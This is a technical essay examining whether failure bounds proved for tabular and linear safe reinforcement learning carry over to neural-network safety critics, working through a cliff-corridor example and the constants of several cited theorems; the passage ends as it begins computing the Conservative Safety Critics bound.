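# Do Safety Theorems for Tabular and Linear Reinforcement Learning Hold for Deep Neural Safety Critics?

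## Safety critics and the guarantees claimed for them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A robot that learns to walk this way will fall many times, and some falls will break it. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit such failures, either in the finished agent or during training. One of its tools is the safety critic, a learned function that estimates how likely the agent is to break a safety constraint later if it takes a given action now.

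Several theorems bound how often an agent with a safety critic will fail. Most of the proofs concern critics that are exact tables or linear functions, while the critics that researchers build for robots are neural networks. Whether such a theorem is informative about a neural critic depends on its exact assumptions and guarantees.

### States, costs and the failure equation

A state *s* describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action *a* is something the agent can do there. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. After each action, the environment returns a reward and moves to a next state *s′*, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. This set-up is a Markov decision process. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end such as a fall, a goal or a time limit.

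A second signal, the cost, represents safety. Safety critics mostly use a binary cost, where c(s) = 1 if state *s* is a failure and 0 otherwise. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a fixed limit. The expected total cost is the average over all the episodes that the same policy could produce.

Many systems also multiply a cost *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a failure ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as a failure now, whereas the two count equally if γ = 1.

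The safety critic Q_C(s,a) then satisfies an equation that links the risk at one step to the risk at the next:

Q_C(s,a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[Q_C(s′,a′)]

E is the average over next states *s′* and the actions *a′* that the policy may pick there. If *s* is a failure, the value is 1 and the episode stops. Otherwise, the risk of an action is the discounted average risk of what follows it. Equations of this recursive form are called Bellman equations. As Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues observe in *Recovery RL* (2020), when γ = 1 and every episode ends at its first failure, Q_C is exactly the probability that the agent will ever fail.

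### A corridor with a cliff

The equation applies, for example, to a corridor of five positions in a row, with a cliff at position 0 and an exit at position 4. The episode ends when the agent reaches either one. From positions 1, 2 and 3, the agent steps towards the exit with probability 0.8 and towards the cliff with probability 0.2. The agent always moves in the direction it chooses, so only its choice is random.

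Set γ = 1 and write V(s) for the probability of falling from position *s*, which is the average of Q_C over the two steps the agent may choose. At the cliff V(0) = 1 and at the exit V(4) = 0. For the other positions the Bellman equation gives:

V(1) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × V(2)

V(2) = 0.2 × V(1) + 0.8 × V(3)

V(3) = 0.2 × V(2) + 0.8 × 0

The solution is V(1) = 21/85, V(2) = 5/85 and V(3) = 1/85, or about 0.247, 0.059 and 0.012. Putting the numbers back in confirms it. For position 1, 0.2 is 17/85 and 0.8 × 5/85 is 4/85, which add up to 21/85. For position 2, 4.2/85 plus 0.8/85 is 5/85, and for position 3, 0.2 × 5/85 is 1/85. (A discount of 0.9 would turn the three values into 0.211, 0.044 and 0.008. A discounted critic reads lower than the real failure probability, even when it solves its equation perfectly.)

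Because steps never go wrong, the risk of a step is the failure probability of the position where it lands. A safety filter blocks any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it does the following.

| Position | Failure probability | Risk of a step towards the exit | Risk of a step towards the cliff | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 0.059 | 1 | Blocks the step towards the cliff |
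| 2 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.247 | Blocks the step towards the cliff |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.059 | Blocks nothing |

An agent under this filter never falls, because the filter blocks the only step to the cliff, at position 1. But the values in the table still describe the unfiltered agent, which falls from position 1 about a quarter of the time, while the filtered agent's failure probability is zero everywhere. In this case the mismatch only makes the filter stricter than necessary. A critic recomputed for the filtered agent would assign zero risk to stepping back from position 2 to position 1, and the filter could allow that step.

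A safety critic always estimates the risk of taking an action and then following a particular policy, but published systems differ in which policy that is. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train the critic on data from policies that the critic has filtered. Thananjeyan and colleagues train it for the combined policy that their robot executes. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, measure risk under a separate backup policy whose only objective is safety, arguing that a critic for the combined policy can block more actions than necessary.

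### Three uses of a critic

The most direct use of a safety critic is to block actions, as in the corridor. Srinivasan and colleagues' filter sets the probability of every action whose estimated risk is above the threshold to zero and scales up the rest. Continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, can't all be checked, so their implementation samples a handful, discards the risky ones and picks from those left. If none passes, the robot executes the least risky action in the sample, however high its risk.

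Designers can also use a critic to penalise risk in the policy's training objective. They add a term ν(ε − Q_C) to the reward, where ε is the highest acceptable risk and ν is a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. Training increases ν while the policy's risk exceeds ε and decreases it otherwise. *Safety Modulation* (2025) similarly adjusts the reward using the sum of the critic's forecast and the cost already incurred in the episode. A penalty makes dangerous actions less likely over many updates, but it doesn't block any particular action. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the standard algorithms of this family, which alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the weight, do not guarantee that the agent meets its constraints during training. Some systems, such as the one in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020),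 use both a filter and a penalty.

The critic's remaining use is to trigger a recovery policy. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' method, a task policy that only pursues reward proposes an action, and a recovery policy acts instead if the critic's value for that action exceeds the threshold. They train the recovery policy to lower the critic's value, so in the corridor it would learn to head for the exit. Across six simulated tasks, the method traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method they tried, and about 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot. These comparisons are good evidence that a neural critic can be useful, but they don't establish an upper limit on the number of failures.

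Filters and recovery policies compare the critic's estimate with a threshold, so a single underestimate that falls below the threshold is enough to let a dangerous action through. A penalty has the same weakness in a milder form. If the critic in the corridor had given 0.09 instead of 0.247 for the step from position 2 to position 1, the filter would have let the agent move back to the edge of the cliff.

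### Tables, weighted features and neural networks

The corridor has six pairs of position and step, and a tabular critic stores a separate number for each. If the agent learns something new about one pair, it changes only that entry. This independence makes tables easy to reason about but useless for a robot with a camera, which will almost never see the same image twice.

Linear function approximation replaces the table with a weighted sum of features, which are known quantities that the designer computes from the state and keeps fixed. The corridor happens to have an exact linear form:

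V(s) = (256/255) × (1/4)^s − 1/255

Two features, the constant 1 and (1/4)^s, therefore reproduce all three failure probabilities with two weights. This property is called realizability, meaning that the chosen form can represent the true values exactly. It would fail if the features were the constant and the position *s* itself, because the true values drop by 16/85 between positions 1 and 2 and by 4/85 between positions 2 and 3, so they don't lie on a straight line. The error that remains even with the best possible weights is the approximation error. Learning from a limited number of episodes adds estimation error.

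A deep critic is a neural network, which learns its features from data along with the weights that combine them. *MESA* (2021) gives the usual training rule in compact form. For each recorded transition from *s* to *s′*, the rule adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its output Q_C(s,a) and the target

c + γ(1 − c) · Q_C(s′,a′)

where a slightly older copy of the same network supplies the value on the right. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. Tabular and linear methods bootstrap as well. With a network, however, an adjustment for one state also shifts the values of other states, including states that the agent has never visited, and the designer has no list of features from which to work out where the shifts will fall.

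### What a guarantee can promise

"Safe" has several meanings in this literature, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes treating them as one as a common mistake. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) distinguish seven ways to formulate a safety constraint. For theorems about safety critics, the important differences are between limits on average cost, limits on the probability of failure, and a ban on any failure.

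**Expected cost below a limit** is the CMDP constraint. If costs can exceed 1, an average cost of 1 per episode is compatible with a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode and with a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint is of this kind and doesn't guarantee that each episode stays within the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli consider such constraints often inappropriate where safety is critical, for the same reason.

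A limit on the **failure probability per episode** caps the chance that the agent enters an unsafe state at least once. Wachi and colleagues show that this chance never exceeds the expected cost, measured as the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on the expected number also limits the failure probability. The expected number can, however, be much larger than the failure probability. If one episode in ten contains five unsafe steps and the others contain none, the expected number is 0.5 and the failure probability is only 0.1. When the first failure ends the episode, as in the corridor, the number of failures is either 0 or 1 and the two quantities are equal (provided γ = 1), which is why papers on safety critics can use them interchangeably.

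Direct limits on probability are generally harder to work with. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) explains that when a constraint limits the probability that total cost crosses a threshold, a small error in the model of the environment can change which policies satisfy it.

A per-episode limit also does little to bound the total risk over a long training run. From position 2, the unfiltered corridor agent falls with probability 1/17, or about 0.059, which is below a limit of 0.1. Over 100 independent episodes, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − (16/17)^100, or about 99.8%.

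**No violation at any step** means that a system that starts in a safe state never enters the unsafe set, a notion that Kushwaha and Biron (2025) take from control theory in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*. The filtered corridor agent satisfies it, but only because the critic's values are exact and steps never go wrong. If every step had even a small chance of going the wrong way, no filter could reduce the probability of a fall to zero. Control theorists usually prove such claims with a certificate, a function of the state whose behaviour along the system's path shows that the path stays safe. Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem whether one common type of certificate remains valid when a learned approximation replaces the exact function.

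**Convergence to a safe policy.** A theorem can also guarantee that the policy will satisfy one of these constraints after enough training. It does not limit the number of failures before then.

### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

Failures during training are harmless in simulation, where only the final policy matters, but they have physical consequences when a robot learns in the real world. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that most theoretical results concern the final policy, and that proofs about the policies used during training typically need extra assumptions, such as a safe policy to start from.

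Wachi and colleagues classify published algorithms by whether they have a safety guarantee during training, after convergence, both, or neither. They list neither guarantee for several of the best-known methods for expected-cost constraints, including constrained policy optimisation and the Lagrangian versions of standard algorithms. They also list neither for conservative safety critics, although Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on failures during training for them. Guarantees during training are much more common among algorithms that constrain every step.

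In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli analyse a critic with a backup policy in three tabular settings. The agent could be called "provably safe" in all three, but the guarantee takes effect at different times. If the designer knows the environment's transition probabilities, the agent stays within its failure limit from the first episode. If the agent has to estimate those probabilities, it stays within the limit with high probability once it has tried every action in every state often enough. If it learns the critic directly without a model of the environment, which is closest to how most deep critics work, the guarantee holds at convergence.

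"With high probability" needs the same care, since it often refers to something other than the chance of an accident. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee over the whole learning process: with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent executes has an expected cost within the limit. If δ = 0.05, then in at least 90% of training runs every executed policy meets the limit on average, though individual episodes can still exceed it. The guarantee does not cover the remaining runs.

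Srinivasan and colleagues are open about the gap between their theorem and their experiments. The theorem states that every policy the agent passes through while learning a new task stays within the safety threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact on every state and action the agent has experienced, and that the earlier training data include everything the agent will encounter later. The researchers write that they make these assumptions for the analysis "but *not* in our experiments", which used a neural network critic, a filter applied to sampled actions, and a fallback for when none passed. Their simulated four-legged robot fell around 5% of the time while learning to walk faster, about a third as often as without the critic. The improvement is real, but it was measured on one system and the theorem does not establish it. Whether a theorem supports a deep critic depends on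 whether its proof covers the critic, policy, stage of training and meaning of "safe" in the system being run.

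## What the tabular and linear theorems assume

Srinivasan and colleagues' proof assumes an exact critic, which no finite amount of experience can produce. Other theorems put an interval around each estimate that contains the true value with high probability, and the agent acts as if the true value were at the dangerous end. The interval's width depends on how often the agent has visited an entry in the tabular case, and on which features it has encountered in the linear case. Convergence proofs instead show that the learning rule eventually settles on the right values. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' bound for conservative safety critics also relies on a limit on how far each update moves the policy.

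### Counting visits in a table

Suppose an agent takes one action in one state *n* times, follows the same policy to the end of each episode, and records whether it failed. The share of failures is an estimate of the true risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities with a limited range, gives the margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the true value by at most

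√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For δ = 0.05 and 1,000 visits, this half-width is about 0.043. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so a half-width of 0.01 requires about 18,400 visits. With no visits, the interval covers everything from 0 to 1, and an agent that acts on the upper end treats the action as certain to fail.

In the corridor, the step from position 1 towards the exit has a true risk of 0.059. If the agent observes exactly that share of falls in 1,000 visits, its interval runs from 0.016 to 0.102. A filter that compares the upper end with a threshold of 0.1 would still block the step, even though it is the agent's only way out.

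A guarantee for the whole learning process needs every interval to hold at once. At 95% confidence each, about five out of 100 would miss the true value. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, therefore use a wider half-width for the immediate cost of each entry:

√(ln(HSAK/δ) / max{1, N})

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, K the number of episodes, and N the number of visits to that entry at that time step. For the corridor's five positions and two actions, with 1,000 episodes of up to 20 steps, the half-width after 1,000 visits is 0.12 instead of 0.043. The increase is modest because the logarithm grows slowly. The bigger problem is that every entry needs its own visits. For a robot with a camera, N would stay at zero for nearly every image.

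Counting failures directly also has a weakness: the counts describe only the policy that produced them, and a learning agent keeps changing its policy. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, instead put intervals around the immediate costs and the transition probabilities, which are the same for every policy. From these they compute a pessimistic cost for each state and action:

estimated cost + half-width for the cost + H × (summed half-widths for the transition probabilities)

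The factor H accounts for the cost of up to 1 that an unexpected next state can add at each remaining step. The least-visited pairs get the largest penalty. To stop the agent from avoiding them forever, Bura and colleagues also add a reward bonus for rarely visited pairs. When they implemented an earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, it was so pessimistic that the agent kept returning to its starting policy for long stretches.

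### A tabular theorem and its constants

Yu and colleagues refine this method in their DOPE+ algorithm. The agent must keep the expected cost of each episode within a budget C̄, and it starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost C̄_b is known and below the budget. They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses during learning stays within the budget. Their measure of violation, which adds up the overshoot from every episode without subtracting for episodes under budget, is therefore zero.

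The price is regret, the total reward the agent gives up compared with following the best safe policy from the start. For DOPE+ it is at most

Õ(H^2.5 · S · √(AK) / (C̄ − C̄_b))

where Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Total regret grows with √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks.

An earlier algorithm, OptCMDP, is not pessimistic about costs, and its bound on total violation is Õ(H²S√(AK)) instead of zero. For the corridor with 1,000 episodes, that expression is about 89,000 even if the hidden factors are all 1. An agent that incurred the maximum cost at every step would reach only 20,000, so the bound is vacuous at this scale. It becomes informative after about 20,000 episodes.

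The zero for DOPE+ has a catch too. One term of its penalty for uncertain transitions is slightly more than

10,000 · H²S² · (ln(HSAK/δ))² / (N − 1)

In the corridor, this term is about 23 million after 1,000 visits, while the true cost of a step is at most 1. The term would fall below 1 only after more than 100 billion visits. Until then, an agent using the proof's constants would find no policy whose pessimistic cost fits the budget, and would have to keep running the baseline. The theorem is correct, but at any realistic scale the agent would be safe because it ran the baseline policy, not because of anything it had learned.

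### What the baseline policy contributes

Bura and colleagues call a known safe policy necessary, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't choose a safe policy for its first episode. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse a rule that uses the baseline throughout learning. Before each episode, the agent computes an upper estimate *w* of the new policy's expected cost. If *w* exceeds the limit α, the agent runs the baseline, whose cost is at most *b*, with probability

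(w − α) / (w − b)

and runs the new policy otherwise.

With a limit of 0.1, a baseline cost of 0.02 and an upper estimate of 0.5, the agent runs the baseline in 83% of such episodes. The expected cost is then at most 0.83 × 0.02 + 0.17 × 0.5, which is about 0.1. The agent can therefore gather data on a policy that is not yet known to be safe.

The rule depends on *w* being a true upper bound. If the new policy has a true cost of 0.5 but the agent estimates 0.15, the agent runs the safe baseline too rarely, only 38% of the time, and the expected cost rises to about 0.32, more than three times the limit.

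The gap *d* between the limit and the baseline's cost determines how much reward this loses. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first looks for a policy with a larger safety gap, then uses it as the baseline. Its regret over T episodes is Õ(√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)), where ρ is the largest gap that any policy can achieve. They prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If ρ is 0.1, reducing *d* from 0.08 to 0.001 raises 1/(dρ) from 125 to 10,000. A baseline that barely meets the limit still works, but learning takes longer.

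Theorems that don't assume a known safe policy give weaker guarantees. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent may be unsafe during an initial estimation phase. The total violation is at most the length of that phase times the largest possible violation per episode, a bound that isn't zero but doesn't grow with further training. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) assumes only that a safe policy exists, and it limits violations but doesn't rule them out.

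Ruling out constraint violations takes more episodes, even when only the final policy has to be safe. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) needs Õ(SAH³/ε²) episodes to return a policy within ε of the best reward if that policy may violate the constraint by up to ε. It needs Õ(SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)) episodes if the policy must not violate the constraint at all, where ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. With episodes of 20 steps and ζ = 2, the second bound is 100 times the first, ignoring constants and logarithms.

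### Widths for linear functions

A linear critic can learn from far fewer visits than a table, because experience with one state and action also applies to others with similar features. Write φ for the list of feature values of a state-action pair. The agent keeps a matrix Λ that starts as the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and adds φφᵀ to it after each visit. The half-width of the interval for a pair is then

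β · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where β is a number that the proof supplies.

With two features and 99 visits, all to pairs with φ = (1, 0), the first diagonal entry of Λ grows from 1 to 100, while the second stays at 1. The half-width for (1, 0) is then β/√100, or β/10. For (0, 1), which the agent has never visited, it is still β. A pair with φ = (0.6, 0.8) has a half-width of about 0.80β, because its larger component is in the direction the agent has not visited.

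A table is the special case of a linear model in which every state-action pair has its own feature. The half-width of the confidence interval after *n* visits is then β/√(1 + n), which shrinks roughly as 1/√n, as in Hoeffding's inequality. When pairs share features, a linear model can also narrow the interval for pairs the agent has never visited, provided their features lie in directions that the visited pairs already cover.

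### Safe actions at every step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) uses these widths to enforce a limit τ on the cost of every action. In each state, the agent computes each action's highest plausible cost and chooses only among actions for which this is below τ. With high probability the agent never violates the constraint, and its regret is Õ(κ√(d³H³T)), where *d* is now the number of features and T the total number of actions taken.

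The agent must know a safe action in every state and the exact cost of that action. The safe action always passes the test, so the agent always has an action it can take. If Δ is the gap between τ and the safe action's cost, and H is the number of steps in an episode, the factor κ is 2H/Δ + 1. For three-step episodes and a gap of 0.1, κ is 61. If the agent doesn't know the safe action's cost, it can estimate it by repeating the action at least 16 ln(K)/Δ² times, where K is the number of episodes. For 10,000 episodes and a gap of 0.5, that is about 590 times.

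Amani and colleagues also assume that, for any action, there are other actions whose features lie on the straight line between it and the safe one, so that the agent can move away from the safe action gradually. Continuous steering angles may satisfy this condition, but a choice between two buttons does not. They give an example with two safe actions in which the agent keeps choosing the worse one because no action lies between them. They remove the condition in a version that picks actions at random, where the limit applies to the expected cost of each step.

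The theorem covers the immediate cost of an action, which the agent observes with some noise right after acting. It does not cover the later failures that a safety critic predicts. In the corridor, stepping from position 2 to position 1 has no immediate cost, although it raises the failure probability from 0.059 to 0.247. To apply the theorem to delayed danger, a designer would have to define an immediate cost that already reflects that danger, which is the quantity a safety critic is meant to learn. The theorem also requires a safe action in every state, so it excludes situations where the agent can no longer avoid failing.

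The constant β also matters. Amani and colleagues set it to the larger of two expressions, one of which contains an unspecified constant. For their simulations, with five features and 10,000 episodes of three steps, the expression without that constant gives about 2.3. If the unspecified constant were 1, β would be about 61, and reducing the half-width in one direction to 0.1 would take about 370,000 visits in that direction. In their simulations, they treat β as a tuning parameter. Those simulations, on synthetic problems, showed no violations, but the theorem covers them only if the tuned β is at least as large as the formula requires.

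### Safe episodes in linear problems

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what a safety critic does, because it constrains whole episodes and estimates long-term values by bootstrapping. It measures safety with a utility, for which higher is safer, and requires the expected total to stay above a limit in every episode. Working backwards from the last step, the agent fits the value of the next step with a linear regression, subtracts a width of the form above, and clips the result to the range of possible values. This gives a pessimistic estimate of how safe a policy is.

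The agent then looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible while the policy's pessimistic estimate stays above the limit. A weight controls how much the policy favours safety over reward. If even the largest weight doesn't give an acceptable estimate, the agent runs a known safe policy for that episode. With high probability, every policy the agent runs meets the constraint, and the agent's regret grows with √K.

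Kitamura and colleagues also bound the number of episodes in which the agent uses only the safe policy because it is still too uncertain about that policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is d³H⁴/ξ², where d is the number of features, H is the number of steps per episode, and ξ is the safe policy's margin above the limit. Even with five features, ten steps and a margin of 1, this gives 1.25 million episodes. The proof covers a single constraint and a fixed starting state.

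The table below compares the premises of the three theorems.

| | Yu and colleagues | Amani and colleagues | Kitamura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Expected cost of each episode | Cost of each action | Expected utility of each episode |
| Features | None, one entry per state, action and time step | Known and fixed | Known and fixed |
| Transitions | Any, over finitely many states | Linear in the features | Linear in the features |
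| Costs or utilities | Unknown, observed with noise | Unknown, linear in the features, observed with noise | Known, linear in the features |
| Safe fallback | A policy below budget, with known expected cost | A safe action in every state, with known cost | A policy with a known safety margin |

The condition on transitions requires the probability of each next state to be a weighted sum of the features. Researchers call a problem with this property a linear MDP. The condition is much stronger than it looks, because it makes the expected value of the next state linear in the features, whatever value each state has. The linear function can therefore represent the target of every regression in the backward pass.

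In the corridor, the linear MDP assumption requires much more than realizability. Two features are enough to represent the random policy's failure probabilities exactly. But the six possible steps lead with certainty to five different positions, so a linear MDP needs at least five features, almost as many as the table has entries. A critic can therefore fit one policy's risk perfectly without meeting the theorem's condition.

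### What a convergence proof covers

Convergence proofs start from the Bellman equation. Applying its right-hand side to a table of estimates gives a new table whose largest error is at most γ times the largest error in the old one, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is below 1, the error bound shrinks with each update, and the update is called a contraction. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce any initial error to less than 1% of its size. The proof does not require confidence intervals, but it assumes that every entry is updated exactly.

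*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to an agent that learns about reward and safety together. Its safety critic estimates a safety margin rather than a probability. The margin is negative in failure states, and the critic estimates roughly the lowest value it will reach if the agent follows its current policy against the worst possible disturbances. A joint value then caps the expected reward at the safety critic's value, so an action with a high reward but a poor safety value gets a low joint value and the agent avoids it.

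Each of the two updates is a contraction only if the other side stands still. The safety update contracts for a fixed policy, and the joint update contracts for fixed safety values. During learning both change, and a tiny change in the joint values can switch the agent's preferred action, which makes the safety values jump. Rao and colleagues deal with this by letting the safety critic learn faster than the joint value. They prove that the joint values approach a set of solutions whose policies earn the highest reward possible while staying safe forever, under these conditions:

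- The numbers of states, actions and disturbances are finite. (The main analysis updates every entry in each round.)
- The learning targets are correct on average, and the learning rates shrink at suitable speeds, with the joint value's rate shrinking faster.
- The estimates never grow without limit.
- The safety critic assigns clearly negative values to actions that could lead to a state from which the agent can no longer guarantee safety.
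- The joint values end up close to a set in which the preferred actions are all safe.
- The designer multiplies the safety margin by a sufficiently large number.

The result depends heavily on the condition on the joint values. Within the required distance, every safe action already ranks above every unsafe one in the worst case, so the agent's policy is safe before the final convergence begins. Rao and colleagues show that the idealised learning process stays in this region once it is there. They don't show that it gets there from an arbitrary start and, as with other convergence guarantees, theirs doesn't limit the number of failures along the way.

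The multiplier can also be large. If the highest reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the riskiest safe policy has a safety value of 0.1, the formula gives about 1,000. As the safety value approaches zero, the required multiplier grows without limit.

For robots, Rao and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks in a method called JointSAC. They tested it in 11 simulated control environments with adversarial disturbances, training five agents in each and running 300 test episodes per agent. Its average cost was at most 0.03 in every environment, while one comparison method averaged 153 in one environment. On the Hopper task, which uses a one-legged jumping robot, a separately trained safety filter was just as safe as JointSAC but earned only about a third of the reward.

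These results show that the joint value is useful well beyond the tabular setting, but not that the theorem holds there. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee of staying in the safe region. They also acknowledge setting the multiplier by trial and error because large values can make training unstable. Even 1,500 test episodes without a failure would only put the failure rate below about 0.2% at 95% confidence, and only for the five agents tested.

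### A checklist of premises

Five premises recur in these proofs, though not every proof needs all of them.

| Premise | What it provides | Status for a neural critic |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability | The critic can represent the true values, or the target of every regression | Possible, but hard to verify |
| Fixed features | Old data keep their meaning, so the widths stay valid | Fails by construction |
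| Coverage or honest widths | The agent knows where its estimates may be wrong | Count-based and linear widths don't carry over, but a substitute could work |
| Stable updates | The estimates approach the right values | The tabular argument fails by construction, though a particular run may be stable |
| A known safe fallback | The agent has something safe to do while it is uncertain | Can hold |

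The assumption of **fixed features** fails most clearly, because a neural network learns its features during training. In the two-feature example, suppose the agent has never visited a certain kind of state, and training changes the network's features for that state from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The computed half-width drops from β to β/10, although the agent has learned nothing about the state. A designer can avoid this by freezing all layers except the last, which makes the critic linear in fixed features. The widths are then valid if those features satisfy the conditions of the linear theorem, but features learned for another purpose are unlikely to do so.

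Whether **realizability** holds for deep critics is less settled. A large network can represent many more functions than a short list of features, and the true risk may well be among them, but neither a low training error nor a good safety record proves that it is. The linear theorems of Amani and colleagues and of Kitamura and colleagues also require the transitions to be linear in the features.

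Networks have no equivalent of a visit count, so valid interval widths must come from another source. Designers often use the disagreement between several networks, and Gaussian processes provide widths under their own assumptions. A substitute would serve the same role in the proofs if its intervals contained the true value at the stated rate for all the states and policies the agent might consider. Computing an interval does not guarantee this coverage, so the designer has to establish it separately.

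The contraction argument for **stable updates** relies on changing each table entry without disturbing the others. A network can only approximate the updated values, and the approximation errors can outweigh the contraction. The tabular proof therefore gives no reason to expect training to converge, though it may still do so in a given case.

**A known safe fallback** doesn't depend on the critic. A legged robot might be able to crouch, and a vehicle might have a tested braking controller. The theorems also require a known cost or safety margin for the fallback, which engineers can sometimes measure before learning starts. But engineers can't settle in advance when the agent should switch to the fallback. In all the theorems with a fallback, that decision depends on an upper estimate of risk, so if the network underestimates danger, the agent can fail to use a fallback that works.

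## Testing one theorem against its own system: Conservative Safety Critics

A network that underestimates danger can leave a working fallback unused. An obvious remedy is to train the critic to overestimate danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues do this with their conservative safety critic, and they prove an upper limit on the agent's failure probability after every policy update. They also report their settings, which can be used to calculate the limit. At those settings, the limit they can guarantee in advance is in the thousands, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

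### How the system learns and acts

The agent starts without a model of its environment or a known safe policy, and it must keep its failure probability per episode at or below a limit χ.

The critic is a neural network that learns by bootstrapping, with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

α × (average Q_C over recorded actions − average Q_C over the current policy's actions)

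Minimising this term raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy favours and lowers the predicted risk of actions common in the recorded data. The weight α, set to 0.5 in the experiments, controls the strength of this effect. The researchers also cap Q_C at 1.

When the agent acts, it draws an action from its policy and accepts it if the predicted risk is at most

(1 − γ)(χ − V̂)

where V̂ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of data collection. This threshold is tiny. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, it is 0.0003 after a round without failures. In the first round it is exactly zero, because the algorithm starts with V̂ equal to χ. After a round in which more than 3% of episodes failed, it is negative, and no action can pass unless the network outputs a negative probability.

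The agent stops after 100 draws so that it doesn't keep sampling forever. In the paper's main text, it takes the least risky of the draws that pass, or the least risky of all the draws if none passes. Either way, it takes the least risky of all the draws, so under that description the threshold has no effect on behaviour. The appendix instead gives 100 as a maximum, which would let the agent stop at the first action that passes.

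After each round, the agent updates its policy to earn more reward, with a Lagrange multiplier that penalises predicted risk. A further constraint keeps the new policy close to the old one. The researchers measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as they differ. Its average over the visited states must not exceed δ = 0.01. (This δ is unrelated to the confidence level δ in the tabular and linear theorems.)

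### How the bound comes together

The proof relies on the advantage A_C(s,a), which is the risk of an action minus the policy's average risk in that state. A positive advantage means that the action is more dangerous than what the policy usually does there. If V(π) is the expected discounted cost of policy π from the start of an episode, a standard identity links two policies:

V(new) − V(old) = 1/(1 − γ) × average advantage of the new policy's actions

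The advantages are relative to the old policy, but the average is over the states the new policy visits. The agent has no data on those states until it runs the new policy, and by then any accident has already happened.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, deal with this by averaging over the old policy's states instead and adding a margin for the error:

2γε_C/(1 − γ)² × average difference between the policies

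The difference in each state is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits the average difference to at most √(δ/2) when the average KL divergence is at most δ. The margin is then at most √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)², where ε_C is the most that the new policy's average risk for its next action differs from the old policy's in any state.

Achiam and colleagues prove this part of the argument for any pair of policies, including neural networks, so it doesn't need tables or linear features. But it uses the true advantages, which the agent doesn't know.

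Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the action filter for the remaining steps. If an action passes, its estimated risk is at most (1 − γ)(χ − V̂). Its estimated advantage is no higher, because the average risk that is subtracted can't be negative. Rearranging gives

V̂ + estimated advantage/(1 − γ) ≤ χ

The proof then replaces the estimates with the true values. The measured failure rate V̂ may be too low by a sampling error ζ, which is added to the right-hand side. The critic overestimates the average advantage by Δ, so the true value is lower and Δ/(1 − γ) is subtracted. With Achiam and colleagues' margin, the result is Theorem 1. With high probability, after every policy update,

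V(new) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)²

The argument from the filter to the theorem has a gap. The filter checks actions drawn from the old policy, but the bound needs an average over the new policy's unfiltered actions, which may include some that the filter would reject. The policy update's constraint could close this gap if the agent enforced it exactly, but the implementation only approximates it with alternating gradient steps.

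Discounting causes another problem. Conservative Safety Critics describes V as the probability of failure and estimates it by counting failures, but the identity and the margin concern discounted cost. Episodes last up to 500 steps, so a policy that always failed at step 350 would have a discounted cost of 0.99^350, or about 0.0297. That is within the limit of 0.03, although every episode ends in failure.

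### The bound at the reported settings

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, γ√(2δ)/(1 − γ)² = 0.99 × 0.1414/0.0001 ≈ 1,400. The four terms are then as follows.

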